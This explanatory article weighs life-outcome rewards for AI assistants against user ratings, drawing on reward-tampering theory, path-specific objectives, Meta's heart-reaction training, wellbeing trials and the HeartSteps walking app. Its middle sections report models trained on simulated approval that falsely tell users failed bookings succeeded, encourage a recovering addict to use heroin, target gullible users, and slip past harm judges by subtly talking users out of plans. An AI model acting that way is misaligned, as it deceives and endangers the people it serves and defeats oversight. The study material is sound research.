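# Objective life outcomes as rewards for AI assistants: can health, work, sleep, relationships and goals replace user ratings?

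## What it means to reward an assistant for life outcomes

An AI assistant is a computer system that converses with people in ordinary language and gives them advice or help. Its developer first trains it on a large amount of text, then adjusts it to produce replies that earn more *reward*, a numerical score. For arithmetic or programming, another program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Advice about a job, a marriage or trouble sleeping has no answer key, so the reward depends mostly on what people think of the reply.

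Rewarding an assistant for life outcomes means basing its reward on facts about the user's life recorded after the conversation. These could include blood pressure, payroll entries, hours slept, time spent with other people, or whether the user reached a goal they had set. The appeal is that flattering users does not get them paid. It is less clear whether the assistant could influence these records in other ways, and whether better records mean a better life.

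### How feedback becomes reward

The usual way to train on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the core method, people compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. People can't compare millions of replies, so developers commonly train a second model on the recorded preferences and use its scores as the reward. User ratings inside a product, such as a thumbs-up or a mark out of ten, can be used in the same process.

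Often the rater is also the person seeking advice. The reply affects that person's mood and beliefs, which then shape the rating. An assistant can therefore earn the same high rating by solving the problem or by only making the person feel that it is solved. Anderson and colleagues give the case of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer (they're probably just busy) gets the better rating each time. No single answer is wrong, but over weeks, such answers can delay an honest look at the situation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood in the moment but brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over a month.

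Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an opt-in mode trained on later results, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. But each user yields only one outcome after several weeks. By then, hundreds of replies and many other events in the user's life have contributed to it, so there is little evidence of which replies helped. One remedy they discuss is a model that predicts the outcome from a partial conversation, so that the assistant can be rewarded at every turn. This helps with the delay, but it also trains the assistant towards conversations that resemble successful ones, and that resemblance can increase without users' outcomes improving.

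Much of what they propose to measure comes from questionnaires that people fill in days or weeks afterwards. People answer later, but the data still comes from their own reports. Life-outcome rewards also change the source of the data.

### Smiles as a reward

The idea of drawing reward from outside the conversation is older than today's assistants. Hibbard (2001) proposed a version of it for machines far more intelligent than people in the column *Super-intelligent Machines*. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then wiring that recognition into more powerful machines to reinforce their behaviour. Hibbard also mentioned "quality of life measures, such as health and wealth" as a further source of reward, and warned against using a single figure such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average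 through the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the wrong things would satisfy such a signal. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular smiley-faces. The image covers two separate arguments, which Yudkowsky set out the same year in the essay *Magical Categories*. The first is that any finite set of labelled photographs fits many concepts, and the machine may learn one its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The second argument applies even if the machine detects smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people,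 so it appears to work, but once it is strong enough, it can force them to smile.

Hibbard (2003) disagreed in a mailing-list message, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky had suggested that a euphoria drug would satisfy the goal of making people happy. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent mind would learn that happiness goes with family life, shelter, exercise, friends and a meaningful vocation, and would act on that knowledge. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the smiley-face story contradicts itself because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites several critics who similarly hold that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

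This reply has some force against the argument about learning but seems to have none against the argument about forced smiles. Even if a machine can distinguish a drugged smile from a contented one, it gets the same reward for both if its reward counts smiles. Hibbard later conceded this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), writing that the 2001 proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". Hibbard's remedy is to evaluate any future state of the world by the values that people hold now, so that a machine gains nothing by changing those values. Hibbard also acknowledges that people's values change for good reasons too, so the design has to relearn them periodically to avoid serving outdated ones.

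A life outcome can be a bad reward even if it is measured without asking the user. A camera can record a smile, for example, but a smile is still a bad reward because the machine can make a person smile without making them happier.

### From message to record

A *subjective rating* is a person's own report of how they feel, how satisfied they are or how good a reply was. An *objective indicator* is a fact about someone's life that others can record without asking how the person feels. *External verification* means that a device, register or person outside the rewarded party's control confirms the fact. An objective indicator can be unverified, as when the only evidence that a user has a job is their own message to the assistant. Health services also use *patient-reported outcome measures*, standard questionnaires on symptoms or functioning that patients fill in, which fall between subjective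 ratings and objective indicators.

All of these are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about. *Gaming* a proxy means raising the score without a matching gain in what it stands for.

Now write M for the assistant's message, B for the beliefs and mood that it leaves the person with, S for the person's rating, D for the decisions the person goes on to make, O for the life outcome and I for the indicator, meaning the record of that outcome. Two routes lead from the message to a score:

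M → B → S

M → B → D → O → I

Each arrow means "has an effect on". Researchers call such a graph a causal influence diagram once they have marked which point is the system's decision and which is its reward, and they use it to work out which variables a system could gain by influencing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the basic rule that the diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains in plain terms that a system has such an incentive if choosing how its action affected this one variable, with every other effect left alone, would matter to its reward. A missing path rules an incentive out, but a path that is present only shows that the incentive may exist (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues,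 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

When the reward is S, mood affects the score directly, so a reply that makes the person feel better is rewarded even if the person then does nothing differently. When the reward is I, mood has no direct effect, and comfort that changes no decision goes unrewarded, which is an improvement over ratings. But B still affects I indirectly, because the person's beliefs and mood drive their decisions. Fear, false hope, shame and exaggerated risks can all move someone towards a recorded outcome, and so can the truth. A designer can't remove this route, because advice works by changing what people believe, and an assistant with no influence over B could not help.

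### Four ways to raise the score

If an assistant that helps people find work is rewarded with user ratings, it can increase its reward by *swaying the report*, which means making users feel helped so that they say they were. Asking them on a form three months later reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, especially if they have kept talking to the assistant.

Rewarding an assistant based on a record allows *measurement tampering*, in which the record changes but the fact it records does not. For example, the assistant might suggest that a cousin with a small firm put the user on the payroll for two weeks without giving them any work. In the diagram, this breaks the link between O and I. External verification is the natural defence, but its strength depends on the register, since faking employment is harder when a tax office cross-checks hours against wages than when the user only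 ticks a box on a web form.

*Steering the person* means pressing or persuading the user into the recorded outcome whether or not it is good for them. For example, the assistant might urge a user to take the first job offer despite its night shifts. Every arrow from M to I still works as drawn and the payroll entry is accurate, so verification cannot detect the steering.

The remaining method is *selection*, which means raising a score by choosing whom to serve or count. A company can market its assistant to people who would soon find work anyway. Selection can also happen without anyone planning it, if the average covers only users still active at day 90 and the assistant's replies happen to discourage the users who are hardest to help, so that they leave. Hibbard's worry about the average happiness of the survivors is also about selection.

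The standard answer to selection is to reward the assistant for *attributable change*, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without its help. If 45 of 100 users are on a payroll after 90 days and 40 would have been there anyway, the attributable change is 5. Nobody can observe the 40 directly, so estimating it requires a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. This correction does not address steering, because a job that someone took only because the assistant frightened them still counts fully as attributable change.

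### What the formal work offers

Everitt and colleagues study *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. They identify two places where the reward the system observes can differ from the reward its designer intends.

The system may change the reward function, or the human feedback that trains it. In one toy world, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that turn the rewards for rocks and diamonds on or off. An agent that simply maximises observed reward turns both on and collects both. The system may also change the information that reaches the reward function. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

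Both have counterparts in an assistant. If the reward is a user's rating, the user's standards are in effect the reward function, and an assistant that makes its users easier to please has changed it. One fix that Everitt and colleagues analyse, which is close to Hibbard's remedy, is to judge future states by the present reward function. This rests on the assumption that the reward function does not itself affect the world. That assumption is plausible for a piece of code, but it fails for ratings because a person's standards shape what they do all day.

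A rule such as "reward the assistant if a payroll entry exists on day 90" is much better protected, because it sits in a computer that the assistant need never touch. The GPS problem remains, since the payroll entry could be false. To address this, they suggest basing reward on the system's overall belief about the state of the world instead of the raw signal. The assistant would then be rewarded when all the evidence, taken together, indicates that the user really holds the job. This would work only if some of the evidence reveals whether the job is real and the developer can read the system's beliefs accurately. External verification roughly amounts to walling off the reward process, and they do not expect that defence to hold indefinitely as systems grow more capable.

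Their analysis covers only tampering, and they say that it leaves open how to specify a good reward. Steering someone into a bad job is a specification problem, because the payroll entry is true and nobody has tampered with the rule, but the rule rewards the wrong thing.

Farquhar and colleagues address steering more directly. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write down what one wants from it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they give a person's political beliefs as an example. They remove the reward for changing those beliefs rather than trying to reward the right ones. Training scores each action by the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had evolved as it would under some harmless default action.

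They illustrate this with an agent that must carry out an errand before an ice cream melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get the 10. An agent with a *path-specific objective* evaluates each plan as though the person stayed put, so the short path appears worthless and the agent takes the long one.

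Applied naively to an assistant, the method would give every reply the same score, because every effect in the chain runs through B and the calculation holds B at its default. A designer would have to split B in two. Knowledge of vacancies, or of a fault in one's CV, could count as a legitimate route to the outcome, while fear, self-worth and ideas about what sort of job is worth having would go into the delicate part. This requires a causal graph that includes the split, a default reply to compare against, and some way to observe states of mind. Farquhar and colleagues list similar difficulties and add that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. They also concede that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity, so one needs further assumptions or a simulation, and nobody has a simulation of an unemployed person that is trustworthy enough for this.

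Even a perfect implementation removes only the incentive. In a simulated content recommender, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy. But the drift continued because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

### Three replies to an unemployed user

In this invented example, a user who has been out of work for some months asks an assistant what to do next. A soothing reply blames a bad market and recommends patience. A candid reply goes through the weak points in the user's applications. A pressuring reply emphasizes the user's shrinking savings and urges them to take the first offer.

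| Reply | Average rating (out of 10) | On a payroll after 90 days | In a job the user would want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 9 | 20% | 15% |
| Candid | 6 | 35% | 30% |
| Pressuring | 5 | 50% | 20% |

A reward based on ratings selects the soothing reply, and one based on the payroll selects the pressuring reply. Only a reward based on the last column would select the candid reply. The payroll still does somewhat better than ratings by that standard, since the chance of a wanted job rises from 15% to 20%, but most of the additional jobs are unwanted. If every wanted job appears on a payroll, the chance of ending up in an unwanted one is 5% after the soothing or candid reply and 30% after the pressuring reply.

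Whether that is bad depends on how much an unwanted job is worth. If a wanted job counts as 1, no job as 0 and an unwanted job as w, the candid reply is worth 0.30 + 0.05w and the pressuring reply 0.20 + 0.30w, so the pressuring reply is better when w exceeds 0.4. For someone about to lose a flat, w may well be higher than that, and the payroll reward would have favored the right reply. It is probably lower for someone with a year's savings and a trade to return to, but the record contains nothing that distinguishes the two people.

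Rewarding only the change attributable to a reply does not alter which reply is chosen. If 20% of such users would have been in work anyway, the three replies add 0, 15 and 30 percentage points, so their order stays the same.

With these figures, no weighted average of the two rewards selects the candid reply. Suppose we rescale ratings to run from 0 to 1, give them weight a, and give the payroll figure the remaining weight. The candid reply then beats the soothing one only if a is below one third, and beats the pressuring one only if a is above three fifths. It works better to set a minimum rating and choose the reply with the best payroll figure among those that users rate at least 6. This is a small example of the constrained training that Anderson and colleagues recommend. But a minimum of 5 would select the pressuring reply and a minimum of 7 would leave only the soothing one, and we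 need the last column to know that 6 is right.

No register records what the user thinks of the job, so somebody has to ask. By day 90, the assistant may have had three months to influence the answer through conversation.

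## Chatbots rewarded by their users' ratings

An assistant that could influence its users' answers might never learn to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small language model would learn this when trained on the approval of simulated users.

### Training on simulated approval

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the current model held many conversations with users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. The researchers then selected the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and trained the model to give more replies like those in the best and fewer like those in the worst. The next round started from the adjusted model. A company that regularly retrains its chatbot on thumbs-up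 and thumbs-down clicks would be doing much the same thing.

In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful and approved when the model encouraged them. One user, a chef who had been drug-free since an overdose, was considering a small dose of heroin with a food critic coming that night. The trained model said taking it was a great idea. On political questions, the model learned to agree with whatever opinion the user's question implied, including support for violence.

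Other users wanted to book a table or a ticket and could not see that the model's booking tool had returned an error. Replies that mentioned the error tended to get poor ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans or kept requesting details as if it had never tried to book.

The remaining conversations were with people undecided about a harmful step, such as a transplant patient tempted to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model played down the risk. Simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. Ratings alone therefore led the model to steer people. This can happen whenever a decision changes how people feel while they are still giving ratings, so steering is not limited to rewards based on payroll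 entries or blood tests.

Before this training, the model had behaved acceptably except in some of its advice to undecided users. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. But the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would reward a chatbot for recommending heroin. Most people probably wouldn't, but Williams and colleagues argue that a few would be enough for a chatbot to learn harmful behavior, and they tested this as well.

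For that test, they made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave the model notes on each user's history and character. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Two test conversations open with the same message, in which a man called Mateo admits to shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. The model offers to explore the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as independent, but when they describe him as gullible, it blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance. In further runs with half the users susceptible, the model could also identify the susceptible users from arbitrary traits, small differences in the first message, or the user's second message, though with slightly more difficulty in some of these settings.

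Such a model is hard to catch by sampling its conversations. If it misbehaves with 2% of users, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Public tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to detect the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

### Attempts to repair the training

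The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even at up to 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which would make a developer more confident in a model that still behaved harmfully.

The other remedy used a second language model as a judge, which removed conversations from training if it found the replies harmful. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, one effect was that the model stopped lying about bookings and instead subtly talked users out of making them. When a film lover mentioned worries about subtitles,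 the model agreed that reading them could be tiring and suggested that a trailer might be a better start than a weekend pass.

That advice looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the booking tool has just failed. A judge can remove the faults it detects, but training still rewards whatever pleases the user and gets past the judge. The user might never find out why they lost interest in going to the festival, whereas they would have discovered a false booking on the day.

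### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Companies have already trained chatbots on ratings from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers preferred it to a thumbs-up because it correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. People return to a chatbot for many reasons, so this correlation does not show that the hearts marked good advice.

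Because hearts are so rare, Meta trained a separate reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one in its context. It learned from a million examples, with the share of hearted replies set at 10%. The model predicted users' clicks very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts.

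Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model. All had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both learned from the judgements of paid annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. A live test randomly assigned users to a version, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with zero, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. If the starting rate was near one in a thousand, a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

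Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly. The version trained most strongly on hearts began to end conversations unnecessarily with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". This is probably because people often send a heart as they say goodbye, so a reply that resembles a farewell scores well even if the user has not finished.

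These effects are far milder than encouraging a relapse. One reason is that hearts supplied only part of Meta's reward and the other scores counteracted them, while Williams and colleagues trained on approval until it stopped rising. The other reason may be that Meta's live test counted hearts, so a user who left a heart and then made a terrible decision would have counted as a success. This evidence suggests that training partly on ratings makes a chatbot more ingratiating and somewhat less useful on average, but it doesn't show whether a small group of susceptible users fares much worse.

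### Mood today and wellbeing next month

Researchers have to measure pleasure and benefit separately to find out whether pleasing conversations help people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* did this with 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census. Each participant talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, so that some sought a relationship with the user and others were cold and formal. They randomised which version each participant used, whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

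Participants reported their mood before and after every conversation. At the start and end of the month, they also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

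| What participants reported | Timing | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | After each conversation | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| How positive they felt | After each conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | +6.0 points |
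| Intention to seek AI companionship | End of month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | End of month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | End of month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

Everyone in this comparison talked to an AI, so the gain in mood is relative to talking to a cold one. That gain shrank over the month, and the advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. The finding of no effect on emotional health is more informative than most such findings because the trial was large. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any lasting benefit of warmer AI over colder AI was tiny.

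The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics, although they had liked their first conversations better. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the questionnaires a month later. The personal-topic group ended about level with them and the politics group somewhat above, which suggests that discussing personal matters meant missing a benefit more than suffering harm. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

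The helpfulness ratings are a point in favour of asking users. Participants enjoyed the warm versions more but didn't rate them more helpful, even minutes after the conversation. A developer who asked "how helpful was this?" would have had less reason to add warmth than one who counted hearts. Retention looks like a worse guide. Among participants, 23% grew sadder at parting from the AI while finding it less appealing, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Such a user might well still be active in their second week.

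Conversations about personal problems can also affect decisions as well as mood. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes, according to Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) in *Tailored to you*. This supports the link from beliefs to decisions in the causal chain, although the evidence is self-reported. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that either had or lacked access to their personal information. Repeated exposure changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Usefulness ratings can therefore change as people get used to a chatbot, so it is risky to compare a new user's ratings with those of someone who has talked to it all week.

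### What Claude users reported

Participants in these trials used an AI because researchers asked them to. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen the company's assistant, Claude. Anthropic questioned 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the 47-page report. Users rated their life satisfaction, their capability, how well they knew their own mind, and their relationships. Anthropic compared the March answers with its logs of how people were using Claude at the time.

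Time spent on Claude's chat service, days active and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four ratings. *Intentionality*, meaning how far people felt their use was deliberate and under control, had the clearest correlations: 0.36 with knowing one's own mind, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Even the highest corresponds to only about 13% of the variation between people. Intentionality is also self-reported, and some people give high marks to everything. When Anthropic adjusted for that habit, the correlations with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

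Between March and September, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, the only significant change among the four. Among returning users aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27. Anthropic can't say that Claude caused this. It had no comparison group of non-users, many young people start a course or a job in September, and changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline. The September averages also come from only 28% of the original group, and those who answered twice may differ from those who didn't. The correlations don't show which way any influence runs either. People who know what they want may find it easier to use an assistant deliberately, and people with little company may open one out of habit. Separating these possibilities requires an experiment. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one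 that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a day.

In the logs from spring 2026, clearly sycophantic replies turned up in 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's. Calculated per user, the gap was 6.1 percentage points, but it fell to 2.3 after Anthropic adjusted for the type of conversation, so much of it reflected what people talked about. By September the rates had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men, which Anthropic attributes partly to its own work on the problem. So a chatbot can flatter some users more than others even if its training doesn't single anyone out, and a developer can apparently reduce flattery without using life outcomes as rewards.

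### A later questionnaire as a rival remedy

These studies measured wellbeing only by self-report, and their results complicate the case for objective indicators, which depends partly on the idea that an assistant can inflate what people say about their own lives. In the UK trial, a month of warm conversation changed people's mood and attachment but not their answers about depression and loneliness. In Anthropic's survey, capability ratings fell even though the company was asking about its own product. A developer who had rewarded the five UK versions by their end-of-month questionnaires would have had no reason to prefer the warm ones, and would not have needed blood tests or payroll data to find this out.

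A payroll entry arrives later than a thumbs-up, is collected by someone other than the assistant, concerns the person's life rather than the reply, and doesn't depend on the person's opinion. Only the last of these differences makes it objective. A questionnaire sent after three months by an independent body shares the other three. A fair test of the payroll reward would therefore compare it with that questionnaire, because an advantage over a thumbs-up could come from any of the four differences.

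Delaying the rating clearly prevents some kinds of gaming. A false restaurant booking earns a good rating only until the couple arrive, and the sense of freedom from skipping a transplant drug may not last long either. But delay helps less if the conversations continue until the survey. The UK questionnaires came at the end of four weeks of near-daily conversation, so delay alone probably does not explain why the scores held steady. It may matter more that the questions were about the person's life in general and not about the AI.

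An independent questioner helps in a more limited way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. A follow-up survey loses this advantage because the person answering is still the user, about whom the assistant has information. An independent questioner can, however, keep the assistant from wording the questions, choosing when they are asked or benefiting from users' politeness towards it. Such politeness is plausible, since 44% of participants in the UK trial chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, although it took extra time.

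The later answers may also be less sound than they look. Nobody checked them against an independent measure of wellbeing, so a small inflation in the answers could have cancelled out a small real harm. Warm AI did change some end-of-month answers, increasing people's intention to seek AI companionship and strengthening their belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points. A follow-up survey that asked people whether they valued the assistant or wanted to keep it might therefore be subject to the same influence as a heart rating.

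The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody had trained any of these systems on the later survey. The booking model's statements were also mostly true until training rewarded it for something else. An assistant rewarded for people's answers to day-90 questionnaires might learn to lower their expectations, or to remind them of their progress just before the survey. This would be harder to learn than pleasing people in the moment. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention are much more difficult to model than hearts. But the same difficulty would slow an assistant learning to give better advice, and it applies to payroll entries as much as to questionnaires.

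Questionnaires may miss some losses, no matter when they are sent or who sends them. In interviews for Anthropic's study, 15% of the 535 users questioned about their abilities described a skill that had deteriorated. According to 虎嗅网, these users did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other users rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided could truthfully report feeling as capable as ever, and only a test without the assistant would reveal the loss.

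## HeartSteps, a walking app rewarded by step counts

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Up to five times a day, it can show a short suggestion on the lock screen, tailored to the time of day, the weather and the person's location. Researchers including Predrag Klasnja and Susan Murphy have tested it in trials since 2015. From the second version onwards, a reinforcement learning algorithm has decided when to send a suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the step count from an activity tracker over the next 30 minutes, so it doesn't depend on the person's opinion of the suggestion.

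### Randomising each message

The app did not learn during the first trial, in which 37 sedentary adults completed six weeks of use (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018, *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*). Five times a day, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise did nothing, which gave 7,770 decision points in total.

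This design isolates the change in steps that the messages cause. Someone who gets a suggestion at lunchtime might have walked out for a sandwich anyway, so the steps that follow don't show what the suggestion did. But if chance alone decides which lunchtimes get a suggestion, then lunchtimes with and without one have the same weather, workload and appetite on average, and any difference in average steps comes from the suggestions. The design compares steps within each person as well as between people, and the team calculated that 32 participants were enough to detect a small effect.

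It works because the outcome follows each message almost at once, whereas a payroll entry may come only after months of conversation.

| Suggestion | Extra steps at the start | Average extra steps over six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 167 (66%) | 35 (14%) |
| To walk | 271 (107%) | 59 (24%) |

The average effect of any suggestion narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The effect of suggestions to walk was significant, but suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. By day 29, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the walking suggestions either. They had expected some fading and listed it as a hypothesis in the trial registration, which Veeva reproduces.

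These are small amounts of exercise. With about three suggestions a day, 35 extra steps per suggestion add up to roughly 105 steps, or about a minute of walking.

### Choosing when to send

The second version, described in *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), uses an algorithm that learns separately for each person over 90 days. The participants had mildly raised blood pressure and wore a Fitbit. At each decision time, the algorithm receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which includes the person's location, the temperature, their steps in the past half hour and the previous day, how much their activity at that time of day varies, how much they use the app, and how many messages they have had recently. The researchers programmed the app to send nothing if the sensors suggest that the person is driving, rather than leaving the algorithm to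 learn this.

The algorithm then compares the expected reward from sending a suggestion with the expected reward from sending nothing. It models the difference as f(s)ᵀβ, where f(s) is a list of features of the state s and β contains a weight for each feature. The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over them, which it initially bases on the results of the first trial and updates every night with the person's own data.

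A method called *Thompson sampling* turns this uncertainty into a decision. The algorithm sends a suggestion with the probability that sending is the better choice:

P(send) = P(f(s)ᵀβ > η)

Here η is an allowance for the later harm of sending a message. Suppose that η is zero and that the algorithm estimates a gain of 0.15 in log steps, about 16% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true gain is positive is then 69%, so the algorithm sends the suggestion with probability 0.69. As evidence accumulates, this probability would usually move towards 0 or 1, but the researchers kept it between 0.1 and 0.8. The algorithm therefore keeps randomizing, which lets researchers compare sending a message with not sending one afterwards.

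Because the reward is logarithmic, going from 100 steps to 200 adds as much reward as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few long walks don't dominate what the algorithm learns. The algorithm also has little room to gain by favoring people who already walk a lot, because it can't choose its users and an active person's usual walking counts equally on both sides of the comparison.

### The delayed cost of a message

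The reward covers only half an hour, but people tire of messages over days. In the first trial's data, suggestions had less effect on people who had recently received many, and their later step counts also tended to be lower. An algorithm that maximised only the next half hour's steps would keep sending suggestions as long as each one produced a small gain, because its reward would not include the later loss they caused.

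Liao and colleagues therefore added a variable called *dosage* to track recent message load. At each decision time, the algorithm multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent any message since the previous decision time. A message's contribution halves in just under three days, and the dosage of a person who got a message every time would approach 20.

The allowance η depends on this dosage, x:

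η(x) = γ[H(x, nothing) − H(x, send)]

H is the algorithm's estimate of the total future reward after each choice, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. So η is the estimated future reward lost by sending a message now. If η were 0.3 in the earlier example, the probability of sending would fall from 0.69 to 0.31.

To estimate H, the researchers assumed that a message affects the future only by raising the dosage. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the deployed version estimated H from the first trial's data because one person's step counts are too few and too noisy. It adds that this probably introduced bias, since the first trial had recruited healthy adults.

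In simulations built from the first trial, the new algorithm earned more reward than ordinary Thompson sampling for 29 of 37 simulated participants. This is encouraging, but the new algorithm also had a second improvement, and the simulation modeled dosage in much the same way as the algorithm.

The correction also measures burden only in lost steps, so η omits the burden on someone who resents the messages but walks just as much. The researchers could add the correction only because they had anticipated this harm and had data on it. The delayed harms of conversation are more varied, and a developer would have to think of each one before correcting for it.

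### The pilot and later trials

Liao and colleagues reported early results from eight people. Participants averaged 288 steps in the half hour after each decision time during their first week, when they had a Fitbit but no app. They averaged 413 in the following weeks, a gain of 125. Seven people gained between 57 and 243 steps, and one lost 38.

This before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence than the first trial. The app introduced other help at the same time, including weekly planning and separate messages about sitting too long. The weather or people's routines may also have changed, and with only eight people, one or two unusual first weeks could affect the result. The size of the gain is another reason for doubt, because the average includes half hours without a suggestion. If the app sent suggestions at most 80% of the time, each would have needed to add more than 150 steps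 to explain the whole gain. Walking suggestions added that many at the start of the first trial, but their average over six weeks was only 59.

The individual records were more useful for finding faults in the algorithm. For the participant who walked less, the algorithm's estimate of the benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Another participant responded strongly at first, then began to lose interest around 10 July, but the probability of sending a suggestion did not begin to fall until 16 July. The researchers began revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

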